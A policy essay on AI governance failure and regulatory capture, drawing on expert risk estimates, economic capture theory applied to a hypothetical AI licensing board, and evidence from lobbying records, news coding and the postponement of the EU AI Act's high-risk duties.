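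Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The scale covers ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. For example, "substantial" harm could mean 1 to 99 deaths, and "severe" harm could mean up to a million. "Catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

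The mean severity is the average level, weighted by these percentages. It can hide large disagreements. Suppose one expert gives 60% to substantial harm (level 3) and 40% to severe harm (level 4). Another gives 20% to negligible harm, 10% each to minor and substantial harm, and 30% each to severe and catastrophic harm. Both means are 3.4, although the first expert sees no chance of a catastrophe and the second sees a 30% chance.

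A catastrophe on this scale can also build up from smaller losses. At $20 billion a year, losses would reach the $100 billion threshold in five years, and one expert thought AI-assisted financial scams already exceeded that rate. Another calculated that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would reach the threshold if they spent a year out of work, even if AI benefited society overall. The 14% for governance failure therefore covers not only a million deaths but also slower, more ordinary ways of losing $100 billion, and political disasters that are hard to compare with either.

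The figures are also beliefs rather than frequencies. There are no past worlds with advanced AI from which to count how often weak governance led to a catastrophe, so the 14% is an average of the experts' answers to a particular question in late 2025. The researchers describe their results this way too, and note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

The figures may be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The study's results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but that is a loose check, since an estimate of 14% would pass even if the forecasters said 2%. The ratings also predate the American measures of 2026, so they describe confidence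 in an earlier set of institutions.

### A cause of harm or a harm in itself?

The experts' written comments show that they did not all mean the same thing by governance failure. One called it "a direct cause of other harms", especially racing and unsafe deployment, and put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40% under business as usual. In this expert's example, countries secretly develop autonomous weapons that end up threatening people far from the intended battlefield. The expert counted deaths from these weapons under governance failure because better governance would have prevented them.

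Another expert, asked who was vulnerable to governance failure, replied that the people who govern are not, because failing at their jobs does not usually hurt them. This is consistent with the first comment, since it concerns who suffers rather than how much. It also means that those best placed to prevent governance failure may lose little if it happens. A third expert thought AI developers were vulnerable, because every developer's employees are exposed to the recklessness of all the others.

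Weak governance and racing can also cause each other. The expert who gave 40% thought weak governance leads to racing, while another thought racing weakens governance, because it encourages lobbying for deregulation and because a change in political climate can redirect a government institute's priorities. Peter Slattery, one of the study's researchers, told Burnham that competitive dynamics are "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Governance failure seems to be an instrumental risk too.

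The experts nevertheless looked to governments and regulators for protection. Their median rating of these institutions' responsibility was 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. The rating combined a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal part in the harm, which included allowing it to happen. A score of 5 might therefore mean that an expert saw regulators as the best hope, as part of the problem, or as both. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the group behind the study, concludes that AI needs rules and systems to enforce them. The same group lists governance failure as a risk, but its conclusion still makes sense because the possibility that a regulator will fail is a reason to build it well.

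One expert objected to the high scores and gave regulators only minimal responsibility for AI-assisted fraud. This expert wrote that calling regulators responsible for AI risks is like calling judges responsible for crime. Regulators' job, on this view, is to hold the right people to account, and if they were to blame whenever they failed, someone would have to govern them too, and so on without end. The comparison is fair for harms that a regulator merely fails to prevent. It works less well for harms that the regulator causes, because a judge who knowingly jails an innocent person is responsible for the injustice. Most legal systems also have higher courts to correct such injustices.

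### Counting the same harm twice

Adding up the harms of AI can count the same harm twice if the total doesn't distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Suppose that in a country with weak oversight, AI-assisted fraud costs $600 million a year and faulty medical models cost $400 million. Competent oversight would halve both losses, so $500 million of the damage is due to governance failure. If a catalogue lists fraud at $600 million, medical models at $400 million and governance failure at $500 million, its total is $1.5 billion. The actual loss is $1 billion, because the $500 million listed under governance failure is already included in the losses from fraud and medical models.

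Leaving governance out altogether can instead make the total too low. Suppose the country's licensing board also orders developers to make their models refuse questions about a minister's corruption, and that this wrongful censorship does $100 million of harm (an artificial figure, but one that makes the sum possible). This harm is neither fraud nor a medical error, so a catalogue with only those two entries would still show $1 billion. Adding everything bad governance is responsible for, now $600 million, would give $1.6 billion, because $500 million of that is already counted under fraud and medical errors. The correct total is $1.1 billion, which adds only the harm the board caused directly.

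The same $1.1 billion can also be divided by whether better oversight would prevent the loss. It would prevent $600 million, made up of $500 million in fraud and medical harm and $100 million in censorship. The other $500 million would be lost anyway. Both divisions are correct, but it would be a mistake to add a figure from one to a figure from the other.

Dividing harm by cause is harder when the harm depends on two causes together. Suppose that $300 million of losses occur only when developers are racing and oversight is also weak. Either ending the race or fixing oversight would save the full $300 million, and doing both would save no more. A catalogue that attributed the full $300 million to each cause would imply a saving of $600 million. The experts said that racing and weak governance make each other worse, which is likely to create many cases like this.

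Overlap between risks also makes their probabilities hard to combine. In the Delphi study, 18 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. These add up to at least 180%, which cannot be a probability. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). But they are not independent, since one disaster could easily count under several headings. If all the risks referred to the same few disasters, the chance of at least one would be no more than the highest single figure, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The researchers did not estimate the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

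Overlap distorts a ranking less than a total, but it still makes the 14% hard to interpret. An expert who attributes every preventable disaster to governance failure should give it a high number, as the one who said 40% did, while an expert who counts only what institutions do directly should give it a much lower one. The study's definition allows both methods, so the average probably mixes them.

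Comparing the two scenarios is a cleaner way to estimate how much weak governance adds to the risk. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. The difference is roughly the risk they thought reasonable efforts would prevent, and calculating it doesn't require a separate entry for governance failure. The estimate is still rough, because the mitigations include efforts by companies as well as governments, and the scenario's description was so brief that different experts may have imagined different policies. Adding up the differences across all 24 risks would also count overlapping risks more than once.

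Governance failure still belongs in a catalogue that people use as a checklist, because leaving out a risk could do much more harm than listing it twice. But if someone adds up the entries, overlapping risks may be counted more than once.

### Weak governance and abusive governance

A regulator that acts quickly and forcefully for a corrupt purpose doesn't fit the repository's definition of governance failure well. None of the other 23 subdomains covers abuse of power by an AI regulator either, though two come close.

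The category of disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale includes automated censorship and propaganda. It would cover a government that uses AI to spy on its critics, but not obviously a licensing board whose chair refuses to approve a model because its developer criticised a minister, since the refusal doesn't require AI. The other relevant category, power centralisation, mainly concerns people who own or have access to powerful AI and the unequal distribution of its benefits. It might include a government that gained control of AI through its regulatory powers, but not a single act of retaliation.

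The experts knew that governments can be dangerous. They mentioned discrimination against Uyghurs, surveillance of American civil servants and governments that benefit from false information, but these comments are spread across the entries for discrimination, disinformation and false information. The severity scale also includes "authoritarian takeover" and a total surveillance state as possible outcomes. An expert could record the harm that an abusive government does, but there was no entry for abuse of the powers that AI laws create.

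Such lists cover harm from AI, and they may leave out abusive regulators because the harm those regulators do comes from a law. This boundary is reasonable, but the repository applies it inconsistently, since it counts underfunding of regulators, which isn't a property of AI systems either. Another likely reason for the omission is that the repository's frameworks mostly come from people who study what AI could do without enough control and have thought less about what the controllers could do.

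The Delphi researchers say they also did not examine the costs or side effects of mitigations, some of which could introduce new trade-offs. Their figures can suggest how much danger better governance might remove, but they don't account for any danger that new governance powers might add.

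## How can a regulator come to serve the industry it regulates?

Regulatory capture is a common explanation for a regulator's failure. Economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how and how often it happens. They developed most of their ideas by studying railways, airlines and trucking, long before anyone proposed licensing AI models.

### Concentrated gains and thinly spread costs

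Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to an industry of five companies and costs the public the same amount. Each company gains $200 million, while each of 300 million people loses $3.33. A company could sensibly spend $20 million on lobbying if that raised the chance of the rule being adopted by more than ten percentage points. A citizen who spent an hour reading the draft rule would lose more than $3.33 worth of time and have almost no chance of changing the result.

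Stigler based his 1971 explanation of capture in *The theory of economic regulation* on this imbalance. In his view, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He argued that people who buy train tickets have a reason to learn about trains, but voters decide rarely and on many issues at once, so they have little reason to study a policy that costs them very little. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries gives them all a reason to support a rival, and may get little credit from voters.

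Stigler based part of this reasoning on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups of producers organise more easily than scattered consumers (ProMarket, 2021). Five companies can agree on how to split a lobbyist's bill, even though each would prefer the other four to pay it.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. He studied the weight limits that American states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislators were simply protecting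 the roads.

His other test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave results he admitted were "not robust". A retrospective in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gave his famous line about regulation as the main example. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

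### What industries want from regulators

In Stigler's account, government can offer an industry its power to coerce. An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices, limits on new competitors, or measures against substitute products, as when butter producers try to suppress margarine. He thought powerful industries usually prefer limits on competitors to cash, because new companies would enter the industry and claim a share of any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new company launch a trunk line since the board's creation in 1938.

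A licensing board for frontier AI models would control entry by design. Under Stigler's theory, established developers would try to make its licences expensive enough to keep smaller rivals out. But even useful safety rules can favour large companies, as the economist Sam Peltzman pointed out (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Drug companies have to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large ones can afford far more easily than small ones. The American banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

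Industries can also use their influence to get weaker rules. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture and think it accounts for most of the recent public concern. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss treat such decisions as plausible but unproven cases of capture.

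### An official who can hide evidence

Stigler's theory explains why an industry wants influence, but explains less about what an agency can offer in return. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988; final version 1991) answered that it can offer to withhold evidence. In their model, Congress regulates a monopoly without knowing whether the company's costs are high or low. The company knows, and an agency investigates. The agency sometimes finds proof, which it cannot forge but can hide by reporting that it found nothing.

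A company with low costs gains if the agency hides proof of this, because Congress then has to offer terms that even a high-cost company could accept. The low-cost company keeps the difference, which is its stake, S. It can share some of this gain with the agency, but favours are an inefficient form of payment. A bribe risks prosecution, and an official may value an expensive dinner at much less than its price. Laffont and Tirole therefore assume that a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the company $(1 + λ), where λ measures the waste.

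The most valuable favour the company can offer without losing money is then worth S/(1 + λ) to the agency. Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency at least that much more for revealing the proof than for reporting that it found nothing:

reward for honesty ≥ S / (1 + λ)

At the imaginary licensing board, the evidence worth hiding would be a failed safety test. Suppose only one examiner has seen proof that a model failed, and hiding it would gain the developer $30 million. If every $1 of benefit to the examiner costs the developer $3 (λ = 2), the developer can offer her favours worth up to $10 million. To outbid it, the board would have to promise her $10 million for reporting the failure. A higher salary would make no difference in this model because she would receive it whatever she reported. (It might help in practice if she feared losing a good job when somebody found out.)

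The board could probably afford such rewards. If developers submit ten models a year, 5% of them are dangerous and the board catches 80% of those, it would pay an average of 0.4 rewards, or $4 million, a year. A bigger problem is that a $10 million reward could bias the examiner. Laffont and Tirole assume that nobody can forge evidence, but AI safety tests often leave room for interpretation, and an examiner who could earn $10 million from a failure might well interpret an ambiguous result as one.

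The board could instead make favours harder to deliver. If a ban on working for developers raised the cost of a $1 favour from $3 to $10, the necessary reward would fall to $3 million. The board could also reduce the developer's stake by having a second team repeat the tests independently. If that team were honest and found the same flaw nine times out of ten, concealment by the first examiner would work only one time in ten, and its expected value to the developer would fall from $30 million to $3 million. The necessary reward would then be $1 million without the employment ban and $300,000 with it.

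Laffont and Tirole, too, emphasise reducing the stakes. In their model, Congress does this by offering a high-cost company less profit for cutting its costs, so a low-cost company gains less from pretending its costs are high. But companies whose costs really are high then have less reason to reduce them, and their customers pay more. A licensing board would face a similar trade-off if it made refusals milder, perhaps by letting developers resubmit a rejected model within a week. Few developers would bribe anyone to avoid such a refusal, but developers would also have less reason to make a model safe before first submitting it.

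The model also casts doubt on the hope that pressure from opposing groups will cancel out. In one version, environmentalists want a polluting monopoly to produce less. The monopoly gains when the agency hides proof that its costs are low, while the environmentalists gain when the agency hides proof that they are high, because Congress orders less production when it is unsure. Both sides therefore benefit from keeping Congress uninformed, and stronger environmentalists can even increase the company's profit. (This may no longer hold if Congress can shut the company down.)

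The R Street Institute, a think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI safety rules. The theory is named after the illegal alcohol sellers and religious campaigners who both benefited from bans on legal sales. On this view, safety campaigners can provide the moral case for rules that protect large AI companies from competitors. This could happen, but the alliance alone does not show that a rule is bad, because the campaigners may be right about the danger even if a large company agrees with them for selfish reasons.

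Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, which they acknowledge is a clear oversimplification. Legislators decide whether to reward an honest examiner, and if they depend on the industry for campaign money, they may prefer that she keep quiet.

### Influence without bribes

Laffont and Tirole thought that cash bribes were possible but uncommon, and that the hope of a future job was more pervasive. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that military officers who were too strict with contractors might damage their chances of a second career. No explicit offer is needed, because an AI examiner can see which of her former colleagues the developers hired. But banning such moves may deter people with rare technical skills from joining an agency, since they would have to give up later work in their field.

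Companies can also make an official's life easier or harder. Laffont and Tirole mention that an industry may refrain from criticising an agency in public, which suits officials who want a quiet life. Carpenter and Moss describe other models, in which an official who wants to serve the public may back down when a company threatens a lawsuit or political retaliation. Such pressure can work even on officials who would never take a bribe.

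Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to try to get the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, abolished. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

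James Kwak, a contributor to their book, calls this process cultural capture. Officials may be unaware of it. For example, AI examiners who used to work for developers may keep their old employers' idea of an acceptable risk. But an examiner may also agree with a developer because the developer is right. Engstrom (2013) argued that capture through ideas is hard to tell apart from ordinary debate, in which some ideas win and others lose.

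Companies can also overwhelm a regulator with information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls the use of excessive information to gain control over a rule "information capture". American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law gives commenters little reason to be brief. Wagner traces the problem partly to 1970s reforms meant to open government to the public. As the record grows longer and more technical, poorer groups drop out, and the agency hears mostly from companies that can afford to continue.

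Suppose five developers each send the licensing board 2,000 pages about a draft rule on testing. At 20 pages an hour, one person would need 500 hours to read them all. The board's 150 technical evaluators can manage that, but a patients' group whose only analyst can spare 100 hours would read a fifth of the pages and have no time left to write a reply.

Information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when no company is trying to manipulate them. Wagner began with rules on pollution and toxic chemicals, but expects the same problem wherever technical questions dominate and the risks are hard to explain to donors and journalists.

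### Why AI may be especially prone to capture

AI changes so quickly that a regulator's knowledge soon goes out of date, and the easiest people for her to ask work at the companies she regulates. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that regulators of new technologies often turn to industry experts because they lack the expertise and resources to do without them. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

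The information gap between AI developers and regulators is also unusually wide. A food inspector can buy a product in a shop and have it tested, but AI evaluators often depend on the developer for access to the system.

Money and expertise are concentrated in a few companies, so they can organise more easily. They can outbid an agency for staff and pay for research that officials later rely on. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, 15 of whom named influence over the agenda as a way the industry affects policy.

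Dickinson concludes that governments should rarely write AI-specific laws and should rely mostly on general law, such as fraud and negligence law, which judges apply case by case. That would give companies fewer special rules to shape in their favor. But judges also depend on evidence that the companies hold, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

Stigler's theory also suggests why AI companies might not get their way. He expected an industry to have more trouble winning favourable rules when the customers who would pay for them are organised. For example, states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, apparently because farmers formed a well-defined group of customers. AI developers sell to banks, hospitals and software companies that have their own lobbyists. Developers also compete with each other, and a rule that protects the largest may hurt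 the rest. Capture therefore seems more likely on obscure questions, such as how many times an evaluator must repeat a test, than on questions that divide the industry or make the news.

### What counts as proof

Stigler thought researchers could work out the real purpose of a regulation by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss consider this method too casual. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. An industry's motive isn't enough to prove capture either, just as an argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder gives the police a reason to investigate the son but not enough evidence to convict him.

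To show capture, in their view, a researcher has to establish three things:

1. **A public interest.** The researcher must define what the policy should achieve, clearly enough for others to challenge the definition.
2. **A shift.** Policy must have moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. **Intent and action.** The industry must have sought the shift, and its efforts must plausibly have caused a substantial part of it.

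Researchers can easily skip the last requirement, as work on American cotton dust rules for textile mills shows. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large companies stopped asking for changes to the rules once they had complied, and he inferred that these companies liked the rules because complying would be expensive for newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules could also have lasted because of inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American law.

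The public interest is hard to define too. Suppose the licensing board's staff recommend a test that costs $5 million per model and catches 80% of dangerous models. After developers lobby for a more demanding one, the board adopts a test that costs $40 million and catches 82%. With ten submissions a year, the extra cost is $350 million a year. If 5% of models are dangerous, the more expensive test catches, on average, one more dangerous model every hundred years, at an extra cost of $35 billion.

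The test looks like a barrier to small competitors, and it would be poor value if a dangerous model typically did $1 billion of damage. But someone who expected $100 billion of damage could reasonably support it. So whether the policy moved away from the public interest depends on a disputed estimate of the harm. Emails in which developers said they wanted the test in order to exclude rivals would show their intent, but not that the test was a bad idea.

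Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests treating the intent of statutes as a measure of the public interest, which avoids having to choose among such estimates. Capture then means moving policy away from what the law intended. This standard is less useful if the industry influenced the statute itself.

Few cases meet all three requirements. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest, but say that even there, proof of the industry's intent and action remains elusive. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, called their definition "exceptionally demanding". Wagner says information capture can happen without any intent to manipulate, so it would often fail the test. Carpenter and Moss accept that their definition may miss some real cases, but believe observers currently diagnose capture far too often.

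Requiring proof of intent makes sense when accusing an existing agency of capture. But a legislature designing a new agency doesn't need to prove that anyone intends to capture it before limiting what its examiners can gain by staying silent about problems.

### Weak and strong capture

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely.

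Suppose an independent licensing board would prevent $1 billion of harm a year and cost society $300 million, for a net benefit of $700 million. If developers' influence meant it prevented only $600 million of harm, the board would be weakly captured, because society would still gain $300 million a year from it. If it prevented only $200 million, the board would be strongly captured, because society would lose $100 million a year by keeping it.

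False assurance can turn weak capture into strong capture. The weakly captured board has a net benefit of $300 million, but hospitals might trust it and stop testing models themselves. If their tests would have saved $350 million, after testing costs, by preventing harm the board missed, the board would instead cause a net loss of $50 million.

Whether capture is weak or strong depends on its results rather than the agency's motives. An agency that acted entirely for the industry could still be only weakly captured if its rules happened to leave the public better off. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, but they suspect that strong capture is far less common.

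Critics who find signs of capture often recommend deregulation. When capture is weak, deregulation would end benefits the public still receives, and it can be a mistake even when capture is strong. If developers had captured a licensing board to escape testing, abolishing the board would give them what they wanted. Replacing it with a board that could require testing would be better for the country.

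## How strong is the evidence that AI policy has been captured?

To prove that companies have captured AI policy, a researcher has to show that industry pressure moved a rule away from the public interest. There is plenty of evidence of pressure, but it is much harder to show that it changed the rules, partly because so many AI rules are new or unfinished. Researchers have looked for evidence in interviews with policy experts, news reports, comments sent to regulators and lobbying records.

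### What policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when none of the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They kept the interviews anonymous so that the experts could talk in more depth about how policy is made.

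The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the six most common answers and three of the rarer ones.

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
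| Academic capture | Influencing research through funding, jobs or access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for example through sponsored content and joint events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
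| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting the work of rule-making bodies | 1 |

Companies can set the agenda simply by publishing a voluntary safety policy that legislators then use as the starting point for a law. They can also steer a debate toward topics where they have the advantage. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

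Most of the experts who discussed harmful outcomes worried about weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One of the two, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where training a single model could cost a billion dollars.

Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that American AI policy has been captured, and most of the experts they interviewed did not believe it had been. The experts named 14 goals for regulation. Nearly all of them cited preventing harm, but they disagreed about the other goals, which makes it hard to say when a policy has moved away from the public interest.

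The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. The list may have prompted some answers, and the sample wasn't random. Information overload may have scored low because few people outside an agency see how much paper it receives.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They first drew up a list of 27 patterns in five groups. Three groups cover direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, and pressure on other companies. A fourth, "elusion of law", includes ignoring laws, stretching their meaning and retaliating against whistleblowers. The largest group covers influence over research and public debate, such as funding academics, exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its risks.

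The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had built up while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two researchers read each article separately, marked the patterns they saw and copied out the supporting passages. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped a pattern if either of them still thought the evidence was too weak.

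They found 249 instances, and at least one in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. Influence over public debate was the most common kind, followed by breaking or stretching existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Almost half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the companies' conduct. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).

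The results depended heavily on how the team chose its articles. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from the team's own collection but in only 2 of the 75 from Reuters. Moves between government and industry appeared in 6 of the 25 and 4 of the 75. The Reuters articles are the better guide to ordinary coverage, although the team also selected those, using headline words such as "OpenAI", "Musk" and "antitrust".

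The low initial agreement suggests that the patterns are hard to recognise consistently. Some also fall well short of regulatory capture. A company that ignores copyright law may go unpunished because enforcement is weak, but it has not changed the law. A minister who repeats an industry's argument may be under the industry's influence, or may simply agree.

There is a more basic reason news coverage cannot show that companies changed the rules. Reporters can easily write about a meeting, a donation or a speech on the day it happens, but finding out whether it affected a law requires comparing successive drafts and working out why each clause changed. If developers asked a legislature to weaken 20 clauses of a licensing law and a newspaper reported every request, a researcher who coded the articles would count 20 instances of lobbying whether the legislature granted every request or none.

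Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what effect any of this had on regulation, but they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than their coding justifies. Their most worrying cases are probably four in which American or British officials still owned part of a company while in public office. Those conflicts of interest are on record, so identifying them doesn't depend on how someone interprets a speech.

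### Who gives evidence to regulators

Wagner feared information capture in the comments that American agencies must consider before issuing a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined comments submitted to ten federal agencies on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. They removed short comments and copies from mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

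Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group, but in comments of equal length they cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate.

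The groups cited research of similar standing. About 42% of citations to research articles were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between groups. More than half of the commenters cited their own work, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. However, when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities.

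Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. That may be too reassuring, because the study compares comments of equal length and so leaves out the sheer volume of material, which was Wagner's concern. The study also excludes extra attachments, such as reports, where a company might put much of its material. Trade associations often speak for companies, so some of the industry's evidence may arrive under the associations' names. The study does show that businesses often make claims to regulators without providing evidence for them.

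It did not measure which evidence the agencies took up, because many of the 40 proposals and requests have not yet led to a rule. Research on other American regulations, which Tran and colleagues summarise, is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that this gives agencies a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

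### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026, so their average monthly spending in 2026 was more than twice that of the previous two years.

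Industry has a much larger presence in AI lobbying than other interests do. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels that year, industry took part in 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings about AI.

Technology investors have also put money into elections. Before the 2026 midterms, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped found a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Birhane and colleagues report that the group pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. That pledge exceeds the three companies' average annual lobbying spending.

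Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation and accountability. This is an exaggeration, since POGO also notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. The disclosures are good evidence that the companies are trying to influence policy, but we can't tell from the totals what they asked for. At least 99 bills before Congress concern AI, and companies also lobby over government contracts and approvals.

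The rise in spending also doesn't mean that lobbying is working. Public criticism was growing and regulation was becoming more likely, so the companies may have been spending more because they were afraid of losing. They might need fewer lobbyists if Congress were firmly on their side.

### Europe's postponed rules

The EU did delay part of a major AI law, the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act, records that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier, on 27 July. The amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

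The Commission's official explanation was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act describes its requirements in general terms, and companies need the standards to know what to do in practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act relies on standards and codes of practice unusually heavily compared with earlier EU product laws. Many governments weren't ready either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that 14 of the 27 member states had not named any national enforcement authorities by the deadline for doing so.

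Lobbying is another possible explanation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained documents that it says show how years of pressure weakened the Act's safety obligations. Birhane and colleagues drew on work by the Observatory and other groups when they described industry's outsized influence in Brussels. They also say the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it had been fully implemented.

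The American government also applied pressure. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw a proposed law on liability for AI, shortly after Vice President JD Vance attacked regulation at the Paris summit. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, asked whether the Commission was following the American agenda. If it was, the industry may have got what it wanted in Europe partly through the American government, or that government may have been pursuing its own aims.

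Carpenter and Moss would require proof that there is a public interest, that policy shifted away from it, and that industry action caused much of the shift. The Act's stated purpose, to promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, is a usable definition of the public interest. The postponement leaves people without some of that protection for at least 16 months. But the duties might not have protected many people in August 2026 if companies did not know how to comply and half the member states had nobody to check compliance. The same amendment also tightened the rules in one respect, by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of people.

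The causal link between lobbying and the postponement is the weakest part of the case. Companies had campaigned for lighter rules, but the missing standards could have led to a postponement even if nobody had lobbied. The case would be stronger if the industry had caused the delay in the standards, which companies have a substantial role in writing. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, an employee of an EU think tank, suggested that some companies might be slowing the standards bodies down on purpose. If that is true, the official reason for the postponement is itself a result of industry influence. But a single anonymous suggestion from early 2024 is weak evidence, and committees that have to agree on difficult technical questions are often slow anyway.

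Capture is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the postponement. Meeting minutes showing that company representatives had held up finished drafts would considerably strengthen the case for capture. A second postponement after the standards were complete would also do so, because the official reason would no longer explain the delay.

### Safety rules as a barrier against rivals

The loudest accusations of capture in 2026 were about rules that had only been proposed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the leading AI companies slow down together. They would prove they were doing so by letting outside evaluators work in their offices, and he named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and independent audits. Within a day, Sam Altman committed OpenAI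 to the same arrangement for evaluators.

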